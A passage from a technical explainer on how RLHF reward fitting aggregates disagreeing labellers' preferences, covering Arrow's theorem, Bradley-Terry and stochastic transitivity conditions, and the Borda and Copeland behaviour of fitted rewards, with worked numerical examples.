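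His theorem, in its usual form, is about rules that turn every possible profile of complete rankings into a ranking for the group, in which ties are allowed. With three or more responses, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- Unanimity: if every labeller prefers y to y', the group ranks y above y'.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of y and y' depends only on how labellers rank those two.
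- Non-dictatorship: there is no labeller whose preferences always become the group's.

Liu and colleagues refer to Robert Wilson's 1972 variant of Arrow's theorem, which replaces unanimity with non-imposition, roughly the requirement that the result depend on the labellers' rankings and not on the rule alone. Their summary is slightly imprecise, because a rule that reverses one labeller's ranking satisfies non-imposition, independence and non-dictatorship, so the variant has to exclude that rule too.

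Arrow's theorem is about how a rule behaves across all profiles, while Theorem 2.1 is about the proportions for a single prompt. Arrow's theorem doesn't imply that a rule fails on any particular profile, so it is consistent with the five-labeller profile having a reward that captures its majorities.

Arrow also didn't require the group's ranking to follow the majorities. In the three-labeller Condorcet paradox, a rule that adds up each response's ranks gives all three responses a total of 6, so they tie. This tie is a legitimate group ranking in Arrow's sense. Under Theorem 2.1 it counts as a failure because each response defeats another, which equal rewards can't express, and any other ranking would also fail.

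Pairwise majority rule satisfies all three of Arrow's conditions, so by his theorem there must be profiles for which it doesn't produce a ranking. The Condorcet paradox is an example. Arrow's theorem also shows that no other rule can satisfy the three conditions and always return a ranking. Adding up ranks always returns one but violates independence, as does fitting a reward to all the comparisons at once.

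### Reproducing the proportions

For the second meaning of "represent", one can solve the Bradley-Terry formula for the gap between two rewards. If P(y ≻ y') is strictly between 0 and 1, then

log(P(y ≻ y') / P(y' ≻ y)) = r(y) − r(y')

The left side is the log-odds of y over y', written L(y, y') below. It is 0 for an even split, positive when y defeats y', and changes sign when the two responses swap places. Adding the log-odds around any three responses gives

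L(y1, y2) + L(y2, y3) + L(y3, y1) = (r(y1) − r(y2)) + (r(y2) − r(y3)) + (r(y3) − r(y1)) = 0

because every reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. So if Bradley-Terry rewards reproduce the proportions, the log-odds around every triple sum to zero.

Conversely, if all the triples sum to zero, a single reward can reproduce every proportion. One such reward, r, assigns 0 to y1 and L(y, y1) to every other response y. For any two other responses y and y', the zero sum around y, y' and y1 means that L(y, y') = L(y, y1) − L(y', y1), which equals r(y) − r(y').

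Because the argument uses only the triples that include y1, checking the condition for nine responses takes only 28 of the 84 triples. Nine responses have 36 proportions, and the formula determines 28 of them from the eight that compare y1 with the others. By contrast, an ordering reward only has to match the direction of each majority.

The condition is older than its use in language models. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1955 that odds should multiply. If labellers prefer y1 to y2 by 2 to 1 and y2 to y3 by 3 to 1, they must prefer y1 to y3 by 6 to 1. Another version is the product rule:

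P(y1 ≻ y2) × P(y2 ≻ y3) × P(y3 ≻ y1) = P(y1 ≻ y3) × P(y3 ≻ y2) × P(y2 ≻ y1)

If a developer independently draws one judgement at random for each of the three pairs, then under the product rule the judgements are equally likely to form a cycle in either direction.

The Condorcet paradox breaks the rule that the log-odds around a cycle sum to zero. Each of its three defeats has a proportion of 2/3, so the odds are 2 to 1 and the log-odds are log 2. Dong and colleagues calculate the sum as 3 log 2, or about 2.08. The equivalent product rule requires both directions of the cycle to be equally likely, but three random judgements, one on each pair, form the majority's cycle with probability 8/27 and the opposite cycle with probability 1/27. Every cycle of three defeats breaks the rule, since three positive log-odds can't add up to zero.

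A reward that reproduces the proportions always orders the responses correctly, because the response that more than half of the labellers prefer in a pair gets the higher reward. But a reward can order the responses correctly without reproducing the proportions. Xiao and colleagues note that even transitive preferences may not fit a Bradley-Terry model. This happens, for example, when three of five labellers rank the responses y1, y2, y3 and the other two rank them in the opposite order.

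| Pair | Votes | Proportion | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 over y2 | 3 to 2 | 0.6 | 0.405 |
| y2 over y3 | 3 to 2 | 0.6 | 0.405 |
| y1 over y3 | 3 to 2 | 0.6 | 0.405 |

Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 order these responses as the majorities do, but the log-odds around the triple sum to 0.405 + 0.405 − 0.405 = 0.405 instead of zero. Given the first two proportions, Bradley-Terry would require odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for y1 over y3, which is a proportion of 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69. The actual proportion is 0.6.

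An argument for multiplying odds helps to explain the mismatch. Hamilton and colleagues describe how Thomas Jech (1983) compared two items, y1 and y3, that had never met, using their results against a third, y2. He counted a win for y1 if y1 beat y2 and y2 beat y3, counted a win for y3 if both results went the other way, and otherwise reserved judgement. If y1 beats y2 with probability 0.6 and y2 beats y3 with probability 0.6, then y1 wins with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and y3 with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The odds for y1 over y3 are 0.36/0.16 = 2.25, the same as in the Bradley-Terry model. Jech thought this the "one and only one correct way" to compare records, which Hamilton and colleagues find a little bold.

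The calculation treats the two results as independent, but in the example the same three labellers prefer y1 to y2 and y2 to y3. If one labeller supplies both judgements, y1 wins the indirect comparison with probability 0.6 and y3 wins with probability 0.4, as in the direct vote. The majority for y1 over y3 is no larger than the majority for y1 over y2, even though y3 is one place lower in the majority's ranking.

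### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Replacing the logistic function with another curve does not remove the problem. The Thurstone-Mosteller model uses the cumulative normal curve, but Hamilton and colleagues report that it usually fits very similarly to the Bradley-Terry model, and for this triple both require a proportion of about 0.69 for y1 over y3. Both belong to a general class, the linear stochastic transitivity models, described in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026). In these models, the proportion preferring one response to another is an increasing function of the gap between their rewards. If y1 defeats y2 and y2 defeats y3, the gap between y1 and y3 is the sum of two positive gaps, so the majority for y1 over y3 must be larger than both of the other majorities. No model in this class can therefore reproduce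 this triple, in which all three majorities are 0.6.

This suggests setting conditions on the proportions without assuming a particular curve. The definitions in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of statistical methods, all assume three responses with P(y1 ≻ y2) and P(y2 ≻ y3) both at least 1/2.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires P(y1 ≻ y3) to be at least 1/2.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the smaller of the other two proportions.
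- Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the larger of them.

A table of proportions has one of these properties if every triple in it does. Strong transitivity implies moderate, and moderate implies weak. If there are no ties, weak transitivity is equivalent to having no cycle of three, and therefore to having no cycle at all. It is then also equivalent, by Theorem 2.1, to having a reward that orders the responses correctly. With ties, weak transitivity is a stronger condition than these, because an even split counts as equality. For example, the proportions from the two labellers who agreed only about y1 and y2 violate it.

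Strong transitivity is necessary but not sufficient for proportions to fit Bradley-Terry. If P(y1 ≻ y3) were 0.8 in the last example, the triple would satisfy strong transitivity and some other increasing curve could fit it, but the log-odds still wouldn't sum to zero, as Bradley-Terry requires.

With all three proportions at 0.6, the triple only just satisfies strong transitivity as the review defines it. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026), an economics paper about random choice, uses a stricter version, which the triple fails: if both other proportions are above one half, P(y1 ≻ y3) must exceed them both. When data exist for every pair, the proportions meet this stricter condition exactly when they can depend on the two responses' rewards alone, rising with the first and falling with the second. Economists call this property simple scalability, and it is the most general sense in which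 a single scale of quality could explain the proportions.

The five-labeller example fails more clearly, even though its defeats form a ranking and an ordering reward exists. B defeats A with a proportion of 0.6, and A defeats C with a proportion of 1, so strong transitivity requires every labeller to prefer B to C. Only three of the five do. Any single scale that follows the majorities puts B further above C than A is, so it can't explain A's larger majority over C.

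Every labeller ranks A above C, but they disagree about B, which each of them puts either first or last. A single number for B can't record both its narrow lead and the strength of the opposition to it. The unanimous preference for A over C causes a further problem for Bradley-Terry, since no finite difference in reward gives a proportion of exactly 1. The main obstacle would remain without unanimity. If P(A ≻ C) were 0.9, Bradley-Terry would still require about 93% of labellers to prefer B to C.

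The table below compares the cases so far, with the responses in each row renamed so that the first defeats the second and the second defeats the third.

| First over second | Second over third | First over third | Ordering reward? | Strong transitivity? | Bradley-Terry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | no | no | no |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | yes | no | no |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | yes | yes, but not in the strict form | no |
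| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 9/13 (about 0.69) | yes | yes | yes |

### Noise in individual judgements

Some of these failures may be noise around one true reward, since people are inconsistent. The simplest models of this noise, including the Bradley-Terry model, give all labellers the same rewards and add independent random errors from a single distribution to them at each comparison. Si points out that every model of this kind has simple scalability. The proportions it produces therefore satisfy strong transitivity, and more noise only pulls them closer to one half. Chance can disturb this pattern when there are few labels, but this sort of noise can't explain a cycle that remains as the number of labels grows.

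Dong and colleagues use a more realistic version in which each labeller has a separate set of rewards and follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The pooled proportion for each pair is the average over labellers, and these averages generally don't follow a Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose each of the three labellers in the Condorcet paradox assigns rewards of 2, 1 and 0 to their first, second and third choices, and then judges noisily. For y1 against y2, the first and third labellers have a gap of 1 and prefer y1 with probability 0.73. The second has a gap of −2 and prefers y1 with probability 0.12. The average is about 0.527, and by symmetry the other two defeats in the cycle have the same proportion. Noise has reduced the majorities from 0.667 to 0.527, but the cycle remains, and the log-odds around it sum to about 0.33. Scaling all the rewards down, which amounts to adding more noise, narrows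 the majorities further but never removes the cycle.

Each labeller has a single reward, but a single reward fails for the group because the labellers want different things. Collecting more labels from the same people would only measure the average more precisely.

Noise could also vary from pair to pair. Two versions of an answer that differ by one obvious mistake are easy to compare, but two essays with quite different virtues are hard to compare. In what Si calls weak utility models, how often one response is chosen over the other depends on the gap between their rewards divided by the difficulty of comparing them. One person could then choose y1 over y2 and y2 over y3 each 90% of the time, but y1 over y3 only 60% of the time, because the last comparison is hard.

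Dividing each pair's reward gap by a positive number for that pair's difficulty doesn't change which response wins the majority, because a positive gap stays positive. Differences in difficulty can therefore explain a failure of strong transitivity but not a cycle. One number per response also no longer accounts for the proportions, because each pair needs its own difficulty number.

In pooled data, difficulty and disagreement can look alike. Si takes an example from a 2018 experiment by John Clithero in which people chose between snacks. KitKat beat M&M's with a proportion of 0.84, M&M's beat Fruit Snacks with 0.58, and KitKat beat Fruit Snacks with only 0.61. Strong transitivity would require at least 0.84 for the last pair. Perhaps chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. But a population with no noise at all would give the same figures:

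| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit Snacks |
| 23% | Fruit Snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit Snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit Snacks | M&M's |

Si tested the two explanations on Clithero's data and on a second experiment, in which people judged how similar images were. In both, differences between people accounted for more of the real choices than difficulty did. That explanation also excluded more randomly generated data, so its better fit did not come from greater flexibility. Judgements of snacks and images may not resemble judgements of model responses, but the result is a reason not to dismiss intransitive majorities as labelling errors.

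Disagreement among labellers can't explain all preference data either. Labellers with consistent rankings can't produce proportions of 0.9 for y1 over y2, 0.9 for y2 over y3 and 0.6 for y1 over y3. At least 80% of them would have to prefer both y1 to y2 and y2 to y3, and so would also prefer y1 to y3. Si shows that noise in each person's choices can't explain these proportions either if each person has simple scalability. For such data, some comparisons must be harder than others.

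### One number per response or one per pair

A developer can avoid all these conditions by training a model of pairwise preferences, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates P(y ≻ y'). The estimate for one pair doesn't constrain the estimate for any other. The only requirement is that swapping the two responses gives the complementary proportion, so that 0.6 becomes 0.4. The model can therefore represent the 2/3 cycle, the triple of 0.6s and the five-labeller table exactly. Liu and colleagues make this point about Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind that uses a neural network to estimate the proportions. They mean that the model can represent any such table in principle, but a particular network may still estimate the proportions badly.

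*Models for Paired Comparison Data* describes one compromise, a 2005 model by Causeur and Husson that gives each item two numbers instead of one. This places the items on a plane and allows intransitive preferences.

Giving each response a single reward is more restrictive than giving each pair its own proportion, but it requires far fewer numbers. A thousand responses need a thousand rewards, but they form 499,500 pairs. To compare sixteen candidate responses to a prompt, a developer runs a reward model sixteen times, whereas filling in the whole table of proportions takes 120 estimates.

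Rewards also ensure that the last stage of training always has a target, because at least one response in any finite set has the highest reward. But a perfectly accurate table may not identify a best response. In the 2/3 cycle, every response loses to another, so the developer needs another rule to choose among them.

The third benefit is that a learned reward can predict proportions for pairs that no labeller has judged. Pukdee and colleagues explain that the Bradley-Terry formula uses the reward to give a proportion for any two responses to a prompt. If Bradley-Terry holds and the comparisons link all the responses together, the known proportions determine every difference between rewards. With nine responses, a chain of eight comparisons would then be enough to calculate the other 28 proportions. An unrestricted table has no such rule for calculating missing proportions, although a neural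 network may still guess them from the text of the responses.

Strong transitivity also makes a table of proportions easier to estimate. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that, under this condition, the estimation error falls roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of responses n grows. Moderate and weak transitivity are too loose for meaningful estimation in the same setting, and so is having no restrictions at all.

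Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry model fits a dataset exactly if, for a given prompt, the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from two sources. Suppose a developer always labels a strong model's response as chosen and a weak model's as rejected. The strong model writes y1 with probability 0.6 and y2 with probability 0.2, while the weak model writes them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4. The data contain y1 chosen over y2 with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and y2 chosen over y1 with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the odds are 6 to 1. These odds equal the ratio of two separate scores, 0.6/0.2 = 3 for y1 and 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 for y2. Each response's reward is the logarithm of its score, and the same calculation works for every pair. These rewards reflect which model tends to write a response, and people's opinions of the responses may be different.

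When labellers disagree, a reward's predictions can be badly wrong without any sign of it in the data. Suppose the labellers in the Condorcet paradox compare y1 with y2 and y2 with y3, but never y1 with y3. Rewards of 2 log 2, log 2 and 0 reproduce both known proportions exactly, but they predict that 80% of labellers prefer y1 to y3, when in fact two-thirds prefer y3. A developer could discover the mistake only by collecting the third comparison. Datasets with a single pair of responses per prompt, such as HelpSteer3-Preference, contain no triples, so nobody can use them to check whether the log-odds around a triple sum to zero.

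## How fitting a reward turns proportions into scores

Reward fitting assigns every response a number even when no reward can represent the labellers' preferences. Suppose the optimiser can change the reward for each response to a prompt independently of the others. The order of the fitted rewards then depends on which pairs the developer has labellers compare, and on whether the developer enters several labels on one pair into the loss separately or as a single majority label.

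### The condition at the minimum

Suppose m labellers judge every pair among n responses, and W(y) is the number of comparisons that y wins. A comparison that y wins against y' adds −log σ(r(y) − r(y')) to the Bradley-Terry loss. By the definition of σ, this equals log(exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y'))) − r(y). Adding up all the comparisons gives

Loss = m Σ log(exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y'))) − Σ W(y) r(y)

where the first sum runs over pairs of responses and the second over single responses. At a minimum, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero. The derivative of the logarithm with respect to r(y) is σ(r(y) − r(y')), so for every response y

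W(y)/m = Σ σ(r(y) − r(y'))

with the sum over all the other responses y'. The left side is the sum of y's observed proportions against the others, which is its Borda score. The right side is the sum of the win probabilities that the fitted rewards give it. Fitting therefore matches each response's total and leaves the separate proportions free to differ.

The rewards must then have the same order as the Borda scores. To see this, define S(t) as the sum of σ(t − r(y')) over all n responses, including y itself. The extra term at t = r(y) is σ(0) = 1/2, so the condition becomes

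Borda score of y + 1/2 = S(r(y))

S is the same function for every response, and it rises with t. A response with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher reward, and responses with equal scores have equal rewards.

According to Xiao and colleagues, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell established this result in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2024). Xiao and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the votes can be any weights that add up to the same total for every pair. The result requires that each response's reward can be set independently of the others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that rewards computed as a linear function of features cannot implement the Borda rule.

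The derivation assumes that the loss has a minimum. It does if, for every way of splitting the responses into two groups, each group wins at least one comparison against the other. If one group won every comparison with the other, raising all its rewards together would keep lowering the loss without ever reaching a minimum.

### The fitted rewards for five labellers

In the five-labeller example, two people rank the responses A, C, B and three rank them B, A, C. A wins 7 of its 10 comparisons, B wins 6 and C wins 2, so the Borda scores are 1.4, 1.2 and 0.4. A therefore gets the highest reward, although B defeats both other responses.

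Setting C's reward to zero and solving the conditions numerically gives rewards of about 1.55 for A and 1.24 for B.

| Pair | Labellers' proportion | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| A over C | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| B over C | 0.60 | 0.78 |

One can check the totals: A's fitted probabilities add up to 0.58 + 0.82 = 1.40, and B's to 0.42 + 0.78 = 1.20.

If A and B had to have equal rewards, the best fit would give each an 80% chance of beating C, because together they win 8 of their 10 comparisons with it. A wins 100% of its comparisons with C, which is 20 percentage points above the fit, and 40% of its comparisons with B, which is 10 points below the even chance that equal rewards imply. Raising A's reward therefore reduces the loss, because A's unanimous win over C outweighs its narrow defeat by B.

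The labellers' rankings also show why A scores higher than B. B's three supporters put A one place below B, while A's two supporters put B two places below A, with C in between. The Borda score counts places, so A gains 2 × 2 = 4 and B gains 3 × 1 = 3, which accounts for the difference between A's 7 wins and B's 6. *Aggregation* describes the property behind this as a weakened form of independence, under which the result may depend on how many responses a labeller places between two others. If those places reflect how strongly people feel, A's lead is reasonable. But C may lie between A and B only because the language model happened to write it.

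Since the loss depends on the votes only through the totals W(y), two groups with the same totals have the same fitted rewards. Suppose three labellers rank the responses A, B, C, one ranks them B, A, C and one ranks them C, B, A. A defeats B by 3 to 2, and both defeat C by 4 to 1. The win counts are again 7, 6 and 2, so the rewards are the same as in the running example, where B defeats A. The fitted rewards therefore can't be used to tell which of A and B most labellers prefer.

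The loss does differ between the two groups. In the running example, the fitted rewards have an average loss of 0.560 per comparison, while a table of the exact proportions would have 0.449. For the second group, the difference is only about 0.002. Dong and colleagues divide this excess loss into an embedding loss, from responses that the model can't distinguish, and an agreement cost, from proportions that no single reward can reproduce. When each response has its own reward, all of the excess loss is agreement cost. A developer needs several labels per pair to measure it.

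How strongly the language model favours A depends on the last stage of RLHF. This stage usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the first-stage model. The best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to its first-stage probability times exp(r(y)/β). If the first-stage model writes A, B and C equally often and β is 1, the trained model writes them about 51%, 38% and 11% of the time. If β is 0.1, it writes A about 95% of the time, even though A's reward is only 0.3 higher than B's. Maura-Rivero and colleagues, who first used this example, assume a negligible penalty and conclude that the model will return A. They don't think a larger penalty is a real remedy, because it keeps the model close to an unaligned pretrained model.

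*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable second choices, and that this could explain why some models feel like "the safe average" even without explicit safety tuning. A is broadly acceptable in this sense, because every labeller ranks it first or second. The example shows how this effect could arise, but other parts of training could also make a model bland.

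### When the fitted order follows the majorities

The fitted order always agrees with the majorities if the proportions satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose y defeats y'. Strong transitivity implies that y does at least as well as y' against every third response z:

- If y' at least ties with z, strong transitivity gives y a proportion against z at least as large as that of y'.
- If z defeats y' but not y, then y has at least half the votes against z and y' has less than half.
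- If z defeats both, its majority over y' must be at least as large as its majority over y.

Since y also gets more than half the votes against y', y has the higher Borda score. The triple with three majorities of 0.6 meets this condition, so its fitted rewards are in the right order even though they don't reproduce the proportions. The five-labeller profile doesn't meet it, because A does better than B against C.

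Without strong transitivity, a Condorcet winner may not come first, but it can't come last. It has more than half the votes against each of the other n − 1 responses, so its Borda score is above the average score of (n − 1)/2. By the same argument, a response that loses to all the others can't come first. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* adds that the Borda rule respects unanimity when every labeller gives a complete ranking, though it lacks pairwise majority consistency.

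In the four-response table from Liu and colleagues, y4 is the Condorcet winner and the other three responses form a cycle. The Borda scores are 1.44 for y1, 1.48 for y2, 1.52 for y3 and 1.56 for y4. The fitted rewards rank y4 first, then y3, y2 and y1. This order contradicts two majorities, y1 over y2 and y2 over y3, although another order would contradict only one. This can happen because fitting a reward minimises the loss rather than the number of majorities contradicted.

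In the three-labeller Condorcet paradox, all three responses have a Borda score of 1, so their fitted rewards are equal. Maura-Rivero and colleagues warn that randomness in training would probably make one reward slightly higher, and the last stage of training would then push the model towards that response for no good reason.

### How a third response changes the order

If the developer removes C from the five-labeller example, only the 3-to-2 vote between A and B remains, and the fitted reward puts B ahead by log(3/2), or about 0.41. Adding C back puts A ahead, although no labeller changes their mind about A and B, and everyone thinks C is worse than A. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give this reversal as their example of how RLHF violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

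Moving C within the rankings can also change the order of the rewards. Suppose B's three supporters rank C above A instead of below it. B still beats A by 3 votes to 2, but the Borda scores become 0.8 for A, 1.2 for B and 1.0 for C, so B now has the highest reward.

Near-copies of a response have a similar effect. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists sensitivity to such clones among the known weaknesses of the Borda rule. Return to the original five rankings and add B′, a version of B with one small mistake, which every labeller puts directly below B. B gains a unanimous win over B′ and another 3-to-2 majority's worth of protection goes to neither side, so it is easiest to see the effect in the scores:

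| Response | Borda score before | Borda score after adding B′ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| B | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B′ | – | 1.2 |

B now comes first. A gains only 0.4 from its comparison with B′, because two of the five labellers prefer A to B′, while B gains a full point. Someone who wanted B to win could therefore add slightly worse copies of B to the comparisons. This could also happen by accident if the language model tends to write many versions of one answer.

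### Unequal sampling of pairs

So far, labellers have judged every pair equally often. If they judge some pairs more often than others, each response's expected number of wins must still match its actual number, but the more common pairs count for more in the sums. Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss is equivalent to minimising the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the labellers' proportions and the fitted probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often labellers compare it. This divergence measures how far one probability is from another and is zero only when the two are equal.

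If a Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the proportions exactly, the weights don't affect the solution, because every divergence can be zero at once. If not, reducing the error on one pair increases it on another, and the weights determine which pairs the model fits more closely. The developer's choice of pairs then influences the ranking of the responses, even with unlimited labels.

Often the language model determines the weights. Suppose it writes response y with probability μ(y), and the developer draws both responses in each comparison independently. The argument with S(t) still works if we multiply each term by μ(y'). The rewards then follow a weighted Borda score, which is a response's average proportion against a response drawn from the model, counting 1/2 when the two are the same.

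In the five-labeller example, A's weighted score minus B's is

0.4 μ(C) − 0.1 μ(A) − 0.1 μ(B)

A gets the highest reward if the model writes C more than a fifth of the time (μ(C) > 0.2), and B does if it writes C less often. If the model improves during training and stops writing C, the order of A and B could therefore reverse in the next round of labelling, even though people's preferences haven't changed.

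If the developer chooses pairs in some other way, even a weighted Borda score may not give the order. Noothigattu and colleagues' 2020 counterexample relied on unequal numbers of comparisons, which a small case can illustrate. Suppose 60% of labellers rank four responses y1, y2, y3, y4 and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. Every pairwise majority is then 0.6, and equal sampling gives Borda scores of 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2, which match the majority ranking. Now suppose the developer collects different numbers of labels for each pair, with every pair still split 60 to 40.

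| Pairs | Comparisons per pair |
|---|---|
| y1 and y2, y2 and y3, y1 and y4 | 100 |
| y1 and y3, y2 and y4, y3 and y4 | 5 |

A 60% majority corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.4. The common pairs place y2 one such gap below y1, y3 another gap below y2, and y4 only one gap below y1. The rare pairs conflict with this placement but have too little weight to change it much. The fitted rewards are about 0 for y1, −0.34 for y2, −0.70 for y3 and −0.45 for y4. They give y4 a 56% chance of beating y3, even though y3 defeats y4.

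*Aggregation* raises the same concern about direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, β times the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability after training to its probability before serves as the reward. The chapter warns that labelling pipelines may oversample long or controversial responses, and that different groups of labellers may judge different pairs. Both change the voting rule that training applies. The chapter also states that DPO changes each response's probability in proportion to its Borda score, which is too strong. With β at 1 and equal starting probabilities, the five-labeller example gives probabilities in the ratio 4.7 to 3.5 to 1, while the Borda scores are in the ratio 3.5 to 3 to 1, so only the order is the same.

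### One majority label for each pair

Xiao and colleagues propose a small change to the loss. Instead of entering each labeller's vote separately, the developer enters one label per pair, which goes to the response that most labellers prefer. The loss becomes

Loss = − Σ log σ(r(y) − r(y'))

where the sum runs over all pairs in which y defeats y'. Assume for now that no pair ties. Every pair then contributes exactly one comparison, as if a single labeller had judged them all, and the number of comparisons that y wins is the number of responses it defeats. This is its Copeland score, w(y). The earlier condition becomes

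w(y) = Σ σ(r(y) − r(y'))

By the same argument, the rewards rank the responses in the same order as their Copeland scores. This is Lemma 3.5 of Xiao and colleagues, who call the method Copeland RLHF. In the five-labeller example, the order is now B, A, C.

Their Theorem 3.4 lists what follows when every labeller ranks all the responses:

- Condorcet consistency: a Condorcet winner defeats n − 1 responses and every other response defeats at most n − 2, so the Condorcet winner comes first.
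- Majority consistency: a response that more than half of the labellers rank first is a Condorcet winner, so it comes first too.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the defeats form a ranking, the Copeland scores along it are n − 1, n − 2 and so on down to 0, so the rewards return that ranking.
- Pareto optimality: if every labeller prefers y to y', y gets a higher reward.

For the last property, anyone who prefers y' to a third response z must also prefer y to z, so y defeats every response that y' defeats. The argument in the paper's appendix ends there, which shows only that y' can't score higher than y. But y also defeats y', so y's score is strictly higher.

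Ties need a separate rule, and they will be common with four labels per pair, as in MultiPref. If the developer leaves out a tied pair, the pairs no longer all have the same weight and the argument fails. Entering half a label in each direction instead keeps the weights equal, and each tie then adds half a point to each response's score.

### Rewards that grow without limit

This proof has a gap. A Condorcet winner has a Copeland score of n − 1, but the right side of the condition is a sum of n − 1 probabilities, each less than 1, so no finite rewards can satisfy the condition. Raising the winner's reward always lowers the loss further, so the loss has no minimum. Without ties, a minimum exists only when the Smith set contains every response, which excludes every profile with a Condorcet winner, including those whose defeats form a ranking.

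The appendix to the paper's first version sets the derivative to zero without establishing whether a minimum exists. Its proof of the lemma therefore doesn't cover the cases that Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency concern.

A penalty on large rewards repairs the proof. Add (λ/2) Σ r(y)² to the loss, for any positive λ. The penalty grows faster than the rest of the loss can fall, so there is now exactly one minimum, where

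w(y) = Σ σ(r(y) − r(y')) + λ r(y)

Adding 1/2 to both sides turns the right side into S(r(y)) + λ r(y), which is again the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. The rewards are finite and have the same order as the Copeland scores. Changing λ changes the gaps between rewards but not their order. In the five-labeller example, the rewards for B, A and C are about 1.76, 0 and −1.76 with λ = 0.1, and about 3.39, 0 and −3.39 with λ = 0.01.

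Stopping early has a similar effect if all the rewards start at zero and training uses gradient descent with very small steps. Whenever two responses have equal rewards, the reward of the one with the higher Copeland score is increasing relative to the other's. That response therefore moves ahead at the start and can't fall behind later, so the rewards rank the responses by Copeland score whenever training stops.

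If the defeats form a ranking, the total loss on a prompt can be used to check that the rewards follow it. A pair adds less than log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss exactly when its rewards are in the right order, so if the total is below log 2, every pair is in the right order.

### What a majority label leaves out

If each pair gets one majority label, a 51% majority and a 95% majority contribute the same term to the loss, so the order is sensitive to small changes near one half. Suppose 51 of 100 labellers rank the responses B, A, C and 49 rank them A, C, B. The Copeland order is B, A, C. If two people move from the first group to the second, A defeats both others and C defeats B, so the order becomes A, C, B, and B falls from first to last. Fitting the reward to all the votes would give the order A, B, C in both cases.

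Majority labels can also hide a large difference. Suppose 90% of labellers prefer y1 to y2, 55% prefer y2 to y3 and 51% prefer y3 to y1. Labellers with consistent rankings can produce these proportions. Each response defeats one other, so all three get the same reward, despite the strong preference for y1 over y2. The Borda scores are 1.39, 0.65 and 0.96, which do separate y1 and y2. The Copeland order can still depend on third responses, since removing y3 would leave y1 ahead of y2.

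When the developer fits all the votes, the gap between two rewards estimates, sometimes badly, how many labellers prefer one response to the other. Majority labels discard that information, so the gap mostly reflects the penalty or the length of training, as the change from 1.76 to 3.39 shows. The last stage of RLHF weighs these gaps against β, so a developer who switches to majority labels has to choose β again.

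Majority labels also cost more because they require many more labellers, which Xiao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their method. They mention that some studies assume developers already train on combined labels. The HelpSteer3-Preference team averaged its labels, however, so combined labels aren't always majority labels.

### One label for each pair

With exactly one label per pair, every proportion is 0 or 1, so fitting all the votes is the same as fitting majority labels, and a response's Borda score equals its Copeland score. Xiao and colleagues conclude in Theorem 3.3 that standard reward fitting satisfies pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency if exactly one labeller judges each pair. This is the previous result with one voter on each pair, and the same penalty repairs its proof.

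Fitting a reward doesn't always preserve Pareto optimality. If three labels form a cycle, the fitted rewards are equal, even though every available label comparing y1 and y2 favours y1. This is a weak objection, because only one label compares them.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem requires a label on every pair. InstructGPT's procedure meets this requirement, except for the pairs that the researchers dropped as ties, if one contractor ranks all the responses to a prompt. But one person's ranking can't contain a cycle, so here the theorem shows only that the rewards will reproduce that ranking. Xiao and colleagues suggest that labellers may not have had to give a strict ranking, in which case the theorem would show more than this. Datasets with two responses per prompt have only one pair for each prompt, and any sensible method will order that pair as the label does.

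When pairs are missing, fitted rewards can contradict a label even if the labels contain no cycle. Suppose eight responses are ordered from best to worst as y1 to y8. Labellers compare only 7 of the 28 pairs, y4 with y1, y2, y3 and y5, and y5 with y6, y7 and y8, and always choose the better response. y4 wins one comparison and loses three, while y5 wins three and loses one. If all the rewards start at zero, the first steps of training raise y5's reward and lower y4's, although labellers preferred y4 to y5. A penalty with λ = 1 leaves the two in the wrong order, while one with λ = 0.05 gives the right order. If labellers had compared every pair, any positive λ would give the right order, but here λ has to be small.

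The theorem also counts a single vote as a "majority", and that vote can easily differ from the majority view of the people who are supposed to count. Suppose the developer picks one of the five labellers at random, separately for each pair. A beats B with probability 0.4, B beats C with probability 0.6, and A always beats C. Then A wins both its comparisons with probability 0.40, B wins both of its with probability 0.36, and the labels form a cycle with probability 0.24. The fitted rewards follow the labels correctly each time, but they put A first more often than B, the Condorcet winner of the whole group. If one randomly chosen labeller instead judges all three pairs, B comes first with probability 0.6.

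### Does the theorem explain why RLHF works?

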